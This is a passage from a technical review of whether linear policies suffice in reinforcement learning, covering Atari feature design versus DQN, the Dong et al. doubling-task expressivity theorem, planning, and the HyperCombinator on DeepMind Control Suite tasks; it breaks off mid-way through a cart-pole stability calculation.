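where φ(s) is a list of features of the screen s, and θₐ is a list of coefficients for action a. The agent usually takes the action with the highest prediction, so it follows a linear policy in those features, apart from occasional random actions that help it explore.

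An algorithm called Sarsa learns the coefficients from errors in the predictions. After each step it computes

δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and s′ and a′ are the next screen and action. If δ is positive, the prediction was too low, and Sarsa raises the coefficients of the features that were present on the screen and, by less, of those that were present shortly before.

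Predicting the score is harder than ranking the actions, and in the six-pixel game this spoils the policy. If all nine screens are equally common, the linear value function that best fits the true values, by least squares, is:

| Ball in column | Left | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The fitted values don't depend on the paddle's position. Wherever the paddle is, each action catches the ball from exactly one of the three columns, so the paddle's pixels on their own don't help to predict a catch. When the ball is in the middle, all three actions have the same fitted value, and an agent that always breaks the tie in the same way catches the ball on five screens instead of seven. Fitting values to the pixels therefore doesn't find a good linear policy, even though one exists.

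The problem disappears if the agent instead has five features, one for each possible position of the ball relative to the paddle, from two columns left to two columns right. The best fit now predicts that the agent is certain to catch the ball by moving right when the ball is one column to the right, staying still when the two line up, or moving left when the ball is one column to the left. The agent catches all seven reachable balls, and what it learns on one side of the screen also applies on the other.

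### The first linear learners

Bellemare and colleagues trained linear value functions with Sarsa on five sets of hand-made features. The simplest set, Basic, divides the screen into 16 × 14 tiles and has one feature for each combination of tile and colour, such as "there is red in this tile", which makes 28,672 features. A larger set, BASS, uses only eight colours but adds a feature for every pair of its basic features, which makes about 1.6 million. A pair feature can indicate that a green player is next to a red prize, but only when they are in two particular tiles. Another set, DISCO, is designed to detect objects and estimate their positions and speeds.

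Researchers tuned the learning methods on five games, tested them on 50 others, and gave each agent 5,000 episodes of practice. In 40 of the 55 games, at least one learning agent did better than simple baselines such as pressing random buttons. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, repeating a single action scored 21, and the best learned policy scored 19. In Pong, a table tennis game played to 21 points, all the agents lost by 19 or 20 points.

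The fifth set of features came from the console's memory instead of the screen. It included each of the memory's 1,024 bits and every pair of bits. Those bits hold the complete state of most games, yet the agent that used them did no better overall than the agents that used the screen. A linear rule therefore needs information in a suitable form, even when the information is complete.

### The deep Q-network

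A year later, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind trained a deep network, which they called a deep Q-network (DQN), on the screen itself (*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2013). Its input is the last four screens, each shrunk to 84 × 84 grey pixels. The first two layers apply the same small filters at many positions across the image, so a filter that responds to a ball in one place also responds to it elsewhere. A further layer computes 256 features of the whole screen, and the last layer is a linear value function of those features. The main difference from the earlier agents is that training also chooses the features.

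DQN had the highest average score of any learning method on all seven games tested. In Pong it won by 20 points on average. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to break bricks, it scored 168, while the linear learner scored 5. It also beat an expert human player on three games.

Two of the linear scores in their comparison seem to be mislabelled. The scores of 996 for Beam Rider and 271 for Space Invaders match Bellemare and colleagues' results for baselines that press one fixed button, either always or 95% of the time. The best linear learners scored 929 and 250. The correction makes little difference to DQN's lead, but it shows that the linear learners scored lower on these two games than policies that ignore the screen.

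### Better features for the same linear learner

In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015) investigated which properties of DQN's deep network mattered for its large lead on Atari games. They built some of these properties into fixed features and kept the linear value function.

They first added features that ignore absolute position. For example, one feature is 1 if a yellow pixel is three tiles below a red one anywhere on the screen. These are the distance features of the six-pixel game on a larger scale, and the total with the Basic set is 6,885,440. The agents trained for 5,000 episodes, as the earlier ones had, and the average result in Pong improved from a 19-point loss to a 5-point win. The new features beat all four earlier screen-based sets in 41 of 53 games.

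Their second change was to add features that compare the current screen with the one five frames earlier, so that the agent can distinguish a ball that is approaching from one that is moving away. The third was to group neighbouring pixels of the same colour into "blobs", which often correspond to objects, and to compute all the features from blobs instead of pixels. This brought the total to 114,702,400 features. Liang and colleagues trained each version for 200 million frames:

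| Game | Early linear learners | Relative positions | With movement | With blobs | 2013 network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 929 | 1,687 | 1,809 | 1,902 | 4,092 |
| Breakout | 5 | 7 | 15 | 47 | 168 |
| Enduro | 129 | 35 | 208 | 257 | 470 |
| Pong | −19 | 11 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Q*bert | 614 | 3,648 | 3,609 | 6,947 | 1,952 |
| Seaquest | 665 | 1,366 | 1,637 | 1,664 | 1,705 |
| Space Invaders | 250 | 505 | 583 | 723 | 581 |

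The last column is only a rough guide, because the 2013 network trained on 10 million frames. A fairer comparison is with a larger 2015 version of DQN, which was tested on 49 games and, like the linear learner, trained on 200 million frames. Liang and colleagues ran their linear learner 24 times on each game. Its middle run beat DQN's published score in 21 games, and its best run did so in 32. The published DQN scores came from one training run per game, using the best weights found during training, while the linear scores came from the final weights. Liang and colleagues conclude that their agent is competitive with DQN but probably slightly worse overall.

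DQN was still much better at Breakout, where the arrangement of all the bricks matters, and generally at shooting games, where the player has to predict where things will be. This suggests that pairs of objects don't capture enough of that information. Replacing pixels with blobs can also lower the score. In Asterix, it fell from 8,929 to 4,401, possibly because the grouping merged separate objects.

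Wabartha and Pineau cite early work on Atari to argue that linear policies aren't flexible enough for complex tasks. Much of the failure in that work came from the inputs, since the same kind of linear rule did far better once people chose features that suited the games. But this doesn't show that a policy linear in the pixels would do well, because the features people supplied included nonlinear functions of the pixels, such as whether yellow appears below red somewhere on the screen.

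With all 18 actions, the resulting linear policy has over 2 billion possible coefficients, compared with about 680,000 adjustable numbers in the 2013 network. Training never changes most of the policy's coefficients because their features never occur. Each feature has a plain meaning, and a Pong screen with six blobs has only about 60 active features, so a reader could add up one action's score by hand. That is impractical for a Battle Zone screen with 412 blobs, which can have about 250,000 active features.

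### Where deep agents stand now

Deep agents have since improved well beyond DQN. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes a 2020 agent that succeeded in 57 games by using a meta-controller, a higher-level program that adjusts how the agent learns in each game. *Learning to Play* also notes that agents had long failed to play a few games well.

Replacing part of a modern deep agent with a linear rule can still lower its scores. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares a deep agent with a version whose value function is linear. The linear version scored 3 instead of 25 in Breakout and 343 instead of 1,480 in Enduro, though the two scored about the same in Asteroids. This experiment changes only one component of the agent, so it doesn't test a linear rule on raw pixels.

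Researchers train and score Atari agents in different ways, so the new agent's 25 in Breakout doesn't mean that it plays worse than DQN, which scored 168 in 2013. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes how much these methods already differed by then.

### Objects instead of pixels

A program that extracts the objects from a game can greatly shorten the list of inputs. Kohler and colleagues distilled DQN agents into simple policies that receive these shorter lists, with 20 inputs for Pong, 180 for Seaquest, 188 for Space Invaders and 452 for Breakout.

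Some fairly readable policies solved Pong (defined here as winning by at least 14 points), and a decision tree gave the best balance of readability and return. The least readable copies did not solve it. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity can help a policy generalise. In Seaquest, where a submarine must shoot enemies, rescue swimmers and surface for air, no copy reached the threshold of 2,000 points. Small neural networks failed too, so the result doesn't show a weakness specific to linear policies.

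Across the four games, trees tended to have the highest returns. Kohler and colleagues plot the returns of linear policies but don't discuss them separately, so the clearest result for linear policies is that one with 3,240 coefficients, plus constants, did not solve Seaquest.

The tree's success in Pong is a little surprising, because a linear policy can compute the height of the ball minus the height of the paddle as a weighted sum of two inputs, while an ordinary tree can only compare one input at a time with a threshold. The training method may partly explain the result, because the linear policies had to imitate which of six actions the DQN agent chose, even though several of those actions move the paddle in the same way. A low return would therefore not rule out a good linear policy for Pong.

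Seaquest is harder for a linear rule, even with a perfect list of objects. Suppose one enemy is just above the submarine and another is just below. If their coefficients are equal, their effects on the choice between up and down cancel, as with the two balls in the six-pixel game. A person would attend to the nearest enemy, but finding it requires comparing distances, which a weighted sum can't do, so a designer would have to compute it beforehand.

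### Short formulas for trained agents

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, tried to extract short formulas from deep reinforcement learning agents. They trained agents on two Atari games, Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner, and on Lunar Lander. For the Atari games, a network compresses the screen into 16 numbers. For Lunar Lander, the inputs are eight physical quantities, such as height, speed and tilt. The researchers recorded each agent's actions over 1,000 episodes and fitted simple policies to them.

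Two of the fitted policies use linear formulas, but only the one called logistic regression is a linear policy in the usual sense. It computes a linear score for each action and chooses the action with the highest score. The other, called linear regression, predicts the number of the action with a single formula and rounds the result to a whole number.

The numbering of the actions is arbitrary, so rounding the formula's output to the nearest action number can give absurd results. In Lunar Lander, action 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine. In one of Qian and colleagues' examples, a lander is falling at a speed of 0.17, and the formula gives 2.02, which correctly fires the main engine. The coefficient on vertical speed is −2.69 and downward speeds are negative, so if the same lander were falling at 0.40, the formula would give 2.64, which rounds to 3. The lander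 would then switch from its main engine to its right engine because it was falling faster. Qian and colleagues themselves call this method ill-posed.

They then let the fitted policies play. The table gives each policy's return as a percentage of the original agent's:

| Game and training method | Decision tree | Highest linear score | Rounded formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100 | 74 | 64 |
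| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100 | 87 | 42 |
| Road Runner, PPO | 103 | 107 | about 0 |
| Road Runner, DQN | 99 | 91 | about 0 |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 82 | 99 | −258 |
| Lunar Lander, A2C | 55 | 45 | −599 |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 46 | 198 | −1,471 |

The table omits the Atari agents trained with A2C, another policy gradient method, because they repeated a single action throughout, which any policy can copy.

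In the highest-score version, linear policies kept most of the original agent's return in both Atari games and did well on two of the three Lunar Lander agents. One linear policy earned 198% of the original agent's return, but that agent was weak. If its return were 60, for example, the linear policy's would be 119, and both would fall short of the 200 that Kohler and colleagues require for Lunar Lander.

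That linear policy was also an unfaithful copy of the DQN agent, choosing the same action in 73% of states, compared with 78% for the tree. Its return was still more than four times the tree's, so it is the better policy to use. But it gives the wrong action for the DQN agent in more than a quarter of states, and its higher return is another sign that it behaves differently from the agent.

### What the reader has to trust

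The Lunar Lander formulas are readable because their inputs are familiar quantities such as height and speed. The Ms. Pac-Man formulas are equally short, but their inputs are called F₁ to F₁₆, and nobody knows what these represent. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this loss of meaning. When they had a language model put the formulas into words, it explained one decision by saying that F₁₃ and F₉ pushed the result up while F₆ pushed it down. Computing those inputs from a screen also requires the network that produces them, which has about 128,000 adjustable numbers if it follows the standard design.

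They tested readability on 50 people, but only with the decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man. The test questions used feature values in the thousands, while their worked examples for the same game use values below 13, so the participants may have read a different version of the tree from the one in the paper.

So better features can make a linear policy work, but much of the computation then happens in the features, where the coefficients don't show it. Named features are easier to check because a reader can compare them with the screen. When Bellemare and colleagues ran their object detector on Seaquest, it correctly grouped the fish together but also put the oxygen bar and a life icon in that group. Even with a sensible coefficient on "fish", a policy would then respond partly to the oxygen bar. A reader could find that mistake by looking at the detector's output, but couldn't check F₁₃ the same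 way because there is no agreed object it is supposed to detect.

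## A constructed one-dimensional task that defeats even small networks

A task with a very simple state can still need a complicated policy. In *Bootstrapping the Expressivity with Model-based Planning*, Dong, Luo and Ma (2019) built a task whose state is a single number between 0 and 1, with two actions and very simple physics. The optimal policy switches between the two actions so often that no small neural network gets close to its return.

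### Doubling and nudging

Call the two actions coasting and nudging. From state s they lead to

coast: next s = 2s mod 1

nudge: next s = 2s + 2^(−H) mod 1

where "mod 1" drops the whole-number part, so 1.3 becomes 0.3. The number H sets how far ahead the agent has to look. Plotted against s, the coasting rule has two linear pieces and the nudging rule has three. The agent gets a reward of 1 whenever s is in the upper half of the range, minus a small charge if it nudges.

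A nudge is tiny at first, but the state doubles at every step, and the nudge doubles with it. H steps after the decision, the nudge has grown to ½, enough to move the state from one half of the range to the other.

A simplified version, in which the agent chooses once and then coasts, shows the effect on the policy. The agent gets a single reward if s is in the upper half H steps after the choice. With H = 2, the nudge is ¼. From 0.30, coasting leads to 0.60 and then 0.20, which earns nothing, while nudging leads to 0.85 and then 0.70, which earns the reward. From 0.40, coasting leads to 0.80 and then 0.60, which earns the reward, while nudging leads to 0.05 and then 0.10, which earns nothing. The agent should therefore nudge at 0.30, coast at 0.40 and nudge at 0.55. The best action changes at every eighth of the range.

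A linear policy can switch only once along the line. Its best choice is to nudge in the first piece and coast everywhere else:

| Steps to the reward (H) | Nudge | Pieces in the best policy | Switches | Share of states where the best linear policy is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 8 | 7 | 62.5% |
| 3 | 1/8 | 16 | 15 | 56% |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 2,048 | 2,047 | 50.05% |

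In the full task, the agent chooses an action and collects a reward at every step, with discount factor γ. Dong and colleagues set H = 1/(1 − γ), so γ is about 0.967 when H = 30.

The optimal policy is easiest to state with s written in binary. Coasting shifts every digit of s one place to the left, and the first digit determines the reward. A nudge adds 1 to the digit that has just arrived in place H, so the agent should nudge whenever digit H + 1 is 0. After H steps the first H digits are all ones, and from then on the agent collects the reward at every step.

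The penalty for nudging, 2(γ^(H−1) − γ^H), keeps this rule optimal. Adding 1 to a digit that is already 1 carries into the digit before it, which can bring a reward forward by one step. Discounting makes the earlier reward worth more, but the penalty is twice that gain. The penalty must also be smaller than the benefit of a useful nudge, which requires γ above 2/3. This is why Dong and colleagues assume that H is greater than 3.

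This policy has 2^(H+1) pieces, or about 2 billion for H = 30, but it can be described in one sentence. The number of pieces is therefore a poor measure of how easily a person can understand a policy. The choice of inputs matters here, as it did in the Atari games, because a linear policy with one coefficient would be optimal if a designer supplied digit H + 1 as a feature.

### The theorem and why it holds

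Dong and colleagues prove that a policy with far fewer pieces can't earn nearly as much. Any piecewise-linear policy with at least 99% of the optimal return has at least Ω(exp(cH)/H) pieces, for some constant c > 0. This means that, for large H, the number of pieces is at least a fixed positive multiple of exp(cH)/H. Their proof gives the same bound for policies with at least 92% of the optimal return.

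The proof divides the range into 2^H equal cells. Digit H + 1 is 0 in the left half of each cell and 1 in the right half, so a policy that takes the same action throughout a cell is wrong in half of it. In every second cell, a wrong choice lowers the return by at least 0.366, roughly the discounted value of one reward H steps later. The agent can't avoid these cells, because under a policy with few pieces the states stay almost evenly spread over the range. Summed over time, the loss is at least 0.088/(1 − γ). The optimal return is at most 1/(1 − γ), so the policy earns less than 92% of it.

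The state spreads evenly because the digit that matters is equally likely to be 0 or 1 from a random start, and flipping it without regard to its value keeps the odds even. A policy with few pieces can't vary its action with the digit, so the state is in the upper half about half the time under any such policy.

This argument gives a sharper result than the published 92%. An agent that always coasts earns about 75% of the optimal return for H = 30 and about 73% when H is very large, and the best linear policy earns almost no more. Dong and colleagues' bound on how uneven the spread can become also implies that, for H = 30, a policy needs more than 2 million pieces to reach 92%.

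The same bound limits neural networks. A standard network with one input and one hidden layer of d units computes a function with at most d + 1 linear pieces, and each further hidden layer multiplies that limit by d + 1. With a fixed number of layers, the limit grows only as a power of d, so the width d has to grow exponentially with H. For H = 30, a network with one hidden layer would need at least a million units.

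Even with an infinitely wide network, a learner can need exponentially many samples to find a near-optimal policy. Dong and colleagues show this for a learner that receives the exact optimal value of each action in every state it visits. It fits a network with one hidden layer to these values, choosing the solution with the smallest weights.

### What the construction leaves open

The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers. A network with H layers can repeat the doubling once per layer, so it can produce exponentially many pieces with few units. Dong and colleagues tried a design that repeats the calculation of future rewards in this way and found it hard to train even on a toy task.

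A version with five actions and continuous motion gives the same exponential bound, so the jumps in the physics aren't essential. The precision required is a more serious limitation, because the agent has to know s to about one part in 2 billion to read digit 31, and no ordinary sensor is that accurate. The theorem also assumes motion without random disturbances, and Dong and colleagues leave the random case open.

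So simple physics doesn't guarantee a simple policy. To see how often the problem arises, Dong and colleagues generated 1,000 random tasks with a horizon of 10 steps. The state was again a number between 0 and 1, and also served as the reward. For each action, they placed the corners at random positions and heights and joined them with straight lines, usually three. In 8.6% of the tasks, the optimal policy had more than 100 pieces.

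They then put the corners of both actions' graphs at the same places and alternated the heights between high and low, so that each graph zigzagged. Of these tasks, 68.7% had optimal policies with more than 1,000 pieces, so complex policies are not confined to one carefully chosen formula. But this percentage is high because the researchers designed the zigzags to produce complexity. With fully random physics, more than nine in ten policies had 100 pieces or fewer.

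### Too small, or badly trained?

Dong and colleagues trained DQN on one zigzag task whose optimal policy has 765 pieces. Even with 16,384 hidden units and a million episodes, DQN didn't find a near-optimal policy. They conclude that the network could not represent a good enough solution.

The largest network had more than enough units to represent the optimal policy, since in one dimension a single hidden layer of about 800 units can switch actions 764 times at any chosen places. It was too small to represent the optimal values exactly, because these have about 40,000 pieces. But although DQN learns values, it needs only their ranking to choose the right action.

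Yang, Ajay and Agrawal (2022), in *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation*, found direct evidence of a training problem on a similar toy task. A network with four layers of 400 units fitted the optimal values badly after 400 passes through the data, even when they trained it on those values directly. Tripling the number of layers didn't help, but training the original network for 2,000 passes did, because networks learn the smooth parts of a function first and the rapid changes much later. When Yang and colleagues fed the state through sine waves with adjustable frequencies, a network fitted the values within 400 passes.

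### Planning instead of storing the policy

An agent that knows the physics can work out its action when it needs one. A planner with a horizon of k simulates sequences of k actions, adds up the rewards from each and uses a learned value function to estimate the rewards after step k. It then takes the first action of the sequence with the highest total.

Dong and colleagues prove that in their task a value function with 2^(H−k+1) pieces is enough for such a planner to act optimally. With H = 30 and k = 10, this is about 2 million pieces instead of 2 billion. But a planner that tries every sequence must check about a thousand before each action, so planning avoids a larger policy by doing more computation. A person can easily check the five linear pieces of the physics, but has to repeat the search to predict the agent's next action.

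On the zigzag task, a planner with a learned model and a value network of only 64 hidden units came close to the optimal return when it looked three steps ahead. Dong and colleagues also added four-step planning to SAC, and to a version of SAC that learns a model, on the MuJoCo locomotion tasks. They show the gains as learning curves and don't list final returns. Planning helped a lot on Humanoid but less on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. When they replaced the learned model with the true physics, planning improved the return in most cases, so model errors explain part of the difference. Planning 16 steps ahead worked badly, probably because these errors build up.

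Better returns from planning don't show that the original networks were too small, since a planner can also correct for poor training. Dong, Luo and colleagues looked for realistic tasks that large networks can't represent and found none. With enough data, SAC matched the best known performance on every task they tried, including turning a cube in a robot hand. Planning made learning faster but didn't improve the final result. In the preprint's abstract, the researchers hypothesise that many real-world tasks have policies more complex than their physics. They left that sentence out of the abstract of the conference version, *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

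Planning has nevertheless become a strong method for continuous control. *Bootstrap Off-policy with World Model* (2025) reports that agents combining a planner with learned values substantially outperform SAC, particularly on tasks with many state variables. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) found that the policy network in one such agent struggled on difficult tasks even though the planner gave it good data. Evers (2026) points out in *EfficientTDMPC* that a planner maximises the return its model predicts, so it can exploit the model's mistakes.

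### Complex values, complex policies

Later theory distinguishes the complexity of the physics and rewards from that of the optimal policy and that of the optimal value function. In *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023) object that Dong and colleagues' family of tasks is narrow and that counting linear pieces doesn't work as a measure of complexity for functions in general. They instead use the size of the logic circuit that computes a function, with a fixed limit on the circuit's depth.

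In their simplest example, the state is a row of n zeros and ones, each action flips two of them, and the agent gets a reward when all are zero. A small circuit can compute how each action changes the state. The value function is complex because the goal is reachable only if the number of ones is even, and no small circuit of fixed depth can determine that for long rows. A good policy is still simple, since the agent can flip any two ones at each step until none are left.

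Zhu and colleagues also fitted small networks to the physics, rewards and value functions of five MuJoCo tasks, and the errors were much larger for the value functions. The tasks include Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, where Mania and colleagues found linear policies with high returns. A value function that is hard to fit is therefore weak evidence that the task needs a complicated policy.

Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that optimal policies can also be hard to represent. They build tasks around puzzles whose solutions are easy to check but may be very hard to find. A small network with a fixed number of layers can represent the physics of these tasks but not the optimal policy. Planning doesn't avoid the difficulty, because the planner would also have to solve the puzzle. In another family of tasks, the physics and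 the optimal policy are both simple and only the value function is complex. Feng and Zhong suggest that the physics is usually the easiest of the three to represent, followed by the policy.

A policy can also be simpler than the dynamics. Dong and colleagues note that part of the state may change in a very complicated way without affecting the reward, and a policy can ignore that part. The simulated legged robots are a practical example, since linear policies can make them run fast even though the physics of foot contact is complicated.

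*Deep neural networks can provably solve Bellman equations for Markov decision processes* (2025) gives a more favourable result for networks. It constructs deep networks that approximate the optimal values and whose size doesn't grow exponentially with the number of state variables. This is compatible with the result of Dong and colleagues, whose task has one state variable and becomes harder as the horizon grows.

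Many practical problems have far simpler optimal policies. Pokou's *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) measures a policy's complexity by the boundaries between its actions. It reviews conditions under which the best action changes in only one direction as the state increases. Examples come from managing queues and stock. A shop, for instance, might reorder whenever its stock falls below a certain level. With one state variable and two actions, such a policy has a single switch, so a linear policy is optimal. One can locate the switch to within a thousandth of the range by checking the policy's action at ten well-chosen states.

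## DeepMind Control Suite: how many linear pieces are enough

Dong and colleagues built their doubling task to need an enormous number of linear pieces, whereas Wabartha and Pineau asked how few a policy needs on ordinary benchmark tasks. They used the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated tasks that includes swinging up a pole on a cart, running as a flat two-legged "cheetah" and standing up as a humanoid. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, so the maximum return is 1,000.

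### How many pieces a trained network uses

Most deep policies for these tasks are already piecewise linear. Their hidden units are rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass on a positive sum unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. A tiny example has one input x and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 1)

u = 4h₁ − 3h₂

When x is below 0, both units are off and u is 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first unit is on, and u = 4x. Above 1, both are on, and u = 4x − 3(x − 1) = x + 3. The network therefore has three linear pieces, one for each pattern of on and off units that can occur. A larger network also follows a single rule of the form Kx + b as long as no unit switches on or off.

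Wabartha and Pineau counted the linear pieces that a network trained with SAC used on Cheetah Run, where the reward depends on forward speed. In an episode of 1,000 steps, it used about 950 different pieces, so it rarely reused one even though running is a repeating motion. Reading the rules behind that episode would require about 950 tables of 102 coefficients each.

Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues studied where so many pieces come from in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They used PPO to train networks of 18 shapes, with 32 to 192 hidden units in one to four layers, on HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant and Swimmer. They then counted how often an episode's path crossed from one piece into another, including crossings into pieces it only passed through between two time steps. The number of crossings was roughly proportional to the number of hidden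 units. Paths from a network with 192 units therefore had about six times as many crossings as paths from one with 32, although both networks were large enough to learn the tasks.

Training itself added fewer pieces than one might expect. Along the path that the finished policy takes, the number of crossings rose by about 50% between the start and end of training. The pieces were also packed about as densely along paths of random actions, which a trained policy has no reason to follow. When Cohan and colleagues trained new networks of the same shapes to imitate the finished HalfCheetah policies, the copies earned similar returns with far fewer crossings. (The copies also started from a different kind of random weights, which may explain part of the difference.)

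Neighbouring pieces can also be nearly identical. In a network with one hidden layer, a unit that switches on changes the coefficients only by the product of its input and output weights, and with a thousand units that change may be tiny. So 950 pieces make the network hard to read, but running may not require 950 different rules.

### Using one rule at a time

Wabartha and Pineau designed a policy called the HyperCombinator, which keeps a short list of linear rules and applies exactly one of them at each step:

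1. A selection network reads the observation and computes a score for every rule on the list.
2. The policy picks the rule with the highest score.
3. It multiplies the observation by that rule's coefficients and adds a constant that all the rules share.
4. A tanh function squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1, which the motors accept.

The versions with 8 and 64 rules are called HC8 and HC64. On Cheetah Run, HC8 has 816 coefficients and HC64 has 6,528. Engineers use a similar design, with two rules and a switch, to swing up a pendulum, but here training finds the rules and the switch.

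Picking the rule with the highest score makes training harder, because a small change in the scores usually leaves the choice unchanged, so the gradient is zero. HyperCombinator training therefore computes the gradient as if the choice were a smooth blend of the rules, though the action still comes from one rule. It also adds random noise to the scores during these updates so that lower-scoring rules get tried, but adds none when the agent acts in the task. Training can still end up using one rule everywhere, which would make the policy linear, so Wabartha and Pineau added a bonus for spreading the choices over all the rules.

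### Scores with 8 and 64 rules

Wabartha and Pineau put the HyperCombinator in place of SAC's policy network and left the networks that predict returns as they were. They trained each version for a million steps on 23 tasks, with ten random seeds per task. A score of 1 corresponds to the highest possible return:

| Policy | Average score | 95% interval | Tasks where it scored at most 3% below the full network |
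|---|---|---|---|
| HC8 | 0.81 | 0.78–0.83 | 13 of 23 |
| HC64 | 0.85 | 0.83–0.87 | 18 of 23 |
| Full network | 0.87 | 0.86–0.88 | – |

Eight rules kept about 93% of the network's average score. This average is an interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarter of all runs, so it barely reflects how badly a policy does on its worst tasks. On 10 of the 23 tasks, HC8 scored more than 3% below the network.

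Wabartha and Pineau chose the HyperCombinator's settings on Cheetah Run and kept them for the other tasks, so the comparison on Cheetah Run slightly favours the HyperCombinator. After a million steps, HC8 was ahead of the full network on this task.

That lead disappeared in runs of 5 million steps, where the network eventually matched or beat both versions on all four tasks. On Cheetah Run, it overtook them after about the first million steps. On Humanoid Stand and Humanoid Run, HC8 and HC64 were ahead between roughly 1 and 3 million steps, and on Humanoid Walk only HC64 was. The scores after a million steps therefore partly reflect how fast each policy learns, and the gap in the table may understate how much a short list of rules lowers the final score.

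Wabartha and Pineau also varied the number of rules on Walker Walk, over 2.5 million steps. With only 4 rules, the average return was above 900. It tended to rise with more rules up to 128, where it came close to the full network's return, and then fell with 256. A policy with 256 rules can do everything that one with 128 can, since half of its rules can go unused, so the drop must come from training.

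Wabartha and Pineau tested whether a policy that switches abruptly between rules copes badly with disturbances. They replaced the agent's actions with random ones for 100 steps in the middle of a Cheetah Run episode. HC8 and HC64 lost no more of their return than the full network did, and HC8 went back to its usual cycle of rules.

### Would a smaller network do as well?

A simpler way to get fewer pieces is to train a smaller network. Wabartha and Pineau trained 24 networks with SAC on Cheetah Run, with one to three layers of 2 to 256 units. The networks that averaged a return of 700 used at least 200 pieces per episode, and those limited to about 100 pieces scored just over 600. The larger networks reached about 800, but HC8 outperformed all 24 networks with eight rules.

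This shows that shrinking the network is a poor way to get a readable policy, but it doesn't isolate the effect of having few pieces, because the smallest networks are also limited in two other ways. A layer of four units has to reduce 17 readings to four numbers before computing six motor commands, so each of its pieces is more restricted than an ordinary linear policy, which can set all six motors independently. The same few units also had to control how much the agent explored at random, while the HyperCombinator uses a separate large network for this.

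Wabartha and Pineau next tried penalising large weights, hoping that a network with many zero weights would use fewer pieces. For a network with two layers of 1,024 units, one penalty gave a return of 815 with 917 pieces, while a penalty ten times as strong gave a return of 0.8 with one piece.

Distillation failed too. A network with 32 hidden units learned to imitate a fully trained one from a million recorded states, but its return on Cheetah Run never got much above 120. Training it on states it had reached itself did not help. Wabartha and Pineau suggest the small network may have made its errors at key moments of the run.

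### Whether anyone has tested a single rule fairly

To support their claim that linear policies can't solve hard tasks, Wabartha and Pineau cite the early Atari work. Elsewhere in the paper, they write more cautiously that linear policies have "a likely reduced ability to solve complex tasks" and that one "might not be expressive enough" for an intricate maze.

Two of the experiments produced a single linear rule, but neither is a fair test. In the first, the networks with one piece scored almost zero, almost certainly because the penalty had shrunk their weights so far that the networks did nothing.

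Wabartha and Pineau compared the HyperCombinator with π-PRL, a method by Qiu and Zhu that learns a decision tree with a linear rule at the end of each branch. On Cheetah Run, the tree lost its branches during training and became a single linear rule. Its average return was still below 400 after 15 million steps, less than half the return HC8 reached in one million.

But π-PRL uses TRPO, an older training method, and a neural network that Wabartha and Pineau trained with TRPO also levelled off just below 400. The best of the ten linear runs peaked at 450. The training method therefore explains much of the gap to HC8, and the experiment gives little reason to attribute the gap to the linear rule. Wabartha and Pineau also trained π-PRL's trees with SAC, and these did worse than HC8 after the first 200,000 steps. But those trees blended the rules from all their branches, so their results don't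 show how well a single linear rule performs either.

Wabartha and Pineau don't report results for a HyperCombinator with only one rule, which would be a plain linear policy. Comparing it with HC8, using the same training method and tasks, would measure what the extra seven rules add. On Walker Walk, the shortest list had four rules. Some training runs may have collapsed to one rule by accident, but they don't report scores for any such runs.

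For swing-up tasks, the claim needs no experiment, because one linear rule cannot both swing up a pole and balance it. There is no known argument of this kind for Cheetah Run or Walker Walk, and the claim is doubtful there because Mania and colleagues found linear policies that make similar bodies in Gym move fast.

Akrour and colleagues compared linear policies and networks more closely, although on other tasks. They trained both with TRPO on three small control tasks and on four walking tasks in PyBullet, a simulator whose robots are heavier than the MuJoCo versions. Across 25 runs per task, the linear policies generally did much worse than the networks. On the four-legged robot, the linear policy had 232 adjustable numbers and the network had 6,544.

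This is better evidence for the claim because only the form of the policy changed, but TRPO may still have missed a good linear policy. The natural policy gradient, a close relative of TRPO, missed much better linear policies for MuJoCo's Walker2d and Humanoid.

### Reading the cart-pole rules

In the suite's Cart-pole Swing-up, the inputs are the cart's position and speed, the sine and cosine of the pole's angle, and the pole's angular speed. The task has a single motor, so HC8 has only 40 coefficients and one constant, which makes it the easiest of these policies to read.

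Wabartha and Pineau found that some rules swing the pole up and others balance it. Two rules have almost the same coefficients, and the policy uses one of them only during long stretches of the other, so the list probably contains fewer than eight distinct behaviours. One rule, which they call B0, does most of the balancing, and the policy sometimes alternates between it and a second rule. Both rules have a large positive coefficient on the pole's tilt, so they push the cart towards the side to which the pole leans. (The paper calls this input cos θ and notes that it is near zero when the pole is upright. With the angle measured from the vertical, that is the sine.)

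B0 also has a negative coefficient on the cart's speed. Wabartha and Pineau explain that a cart moving right makes the pole tilt left, so the rule pushes left to catch it. This sounds reasonable, but the stability test for the pole gives a different answer. Suppose the policy sets the cart's acceleration directly, the pole is a light rod one metre long, and the rule is

acceleration = c₁ × tilt + c₂ × angular speed + c₃ × cart speed

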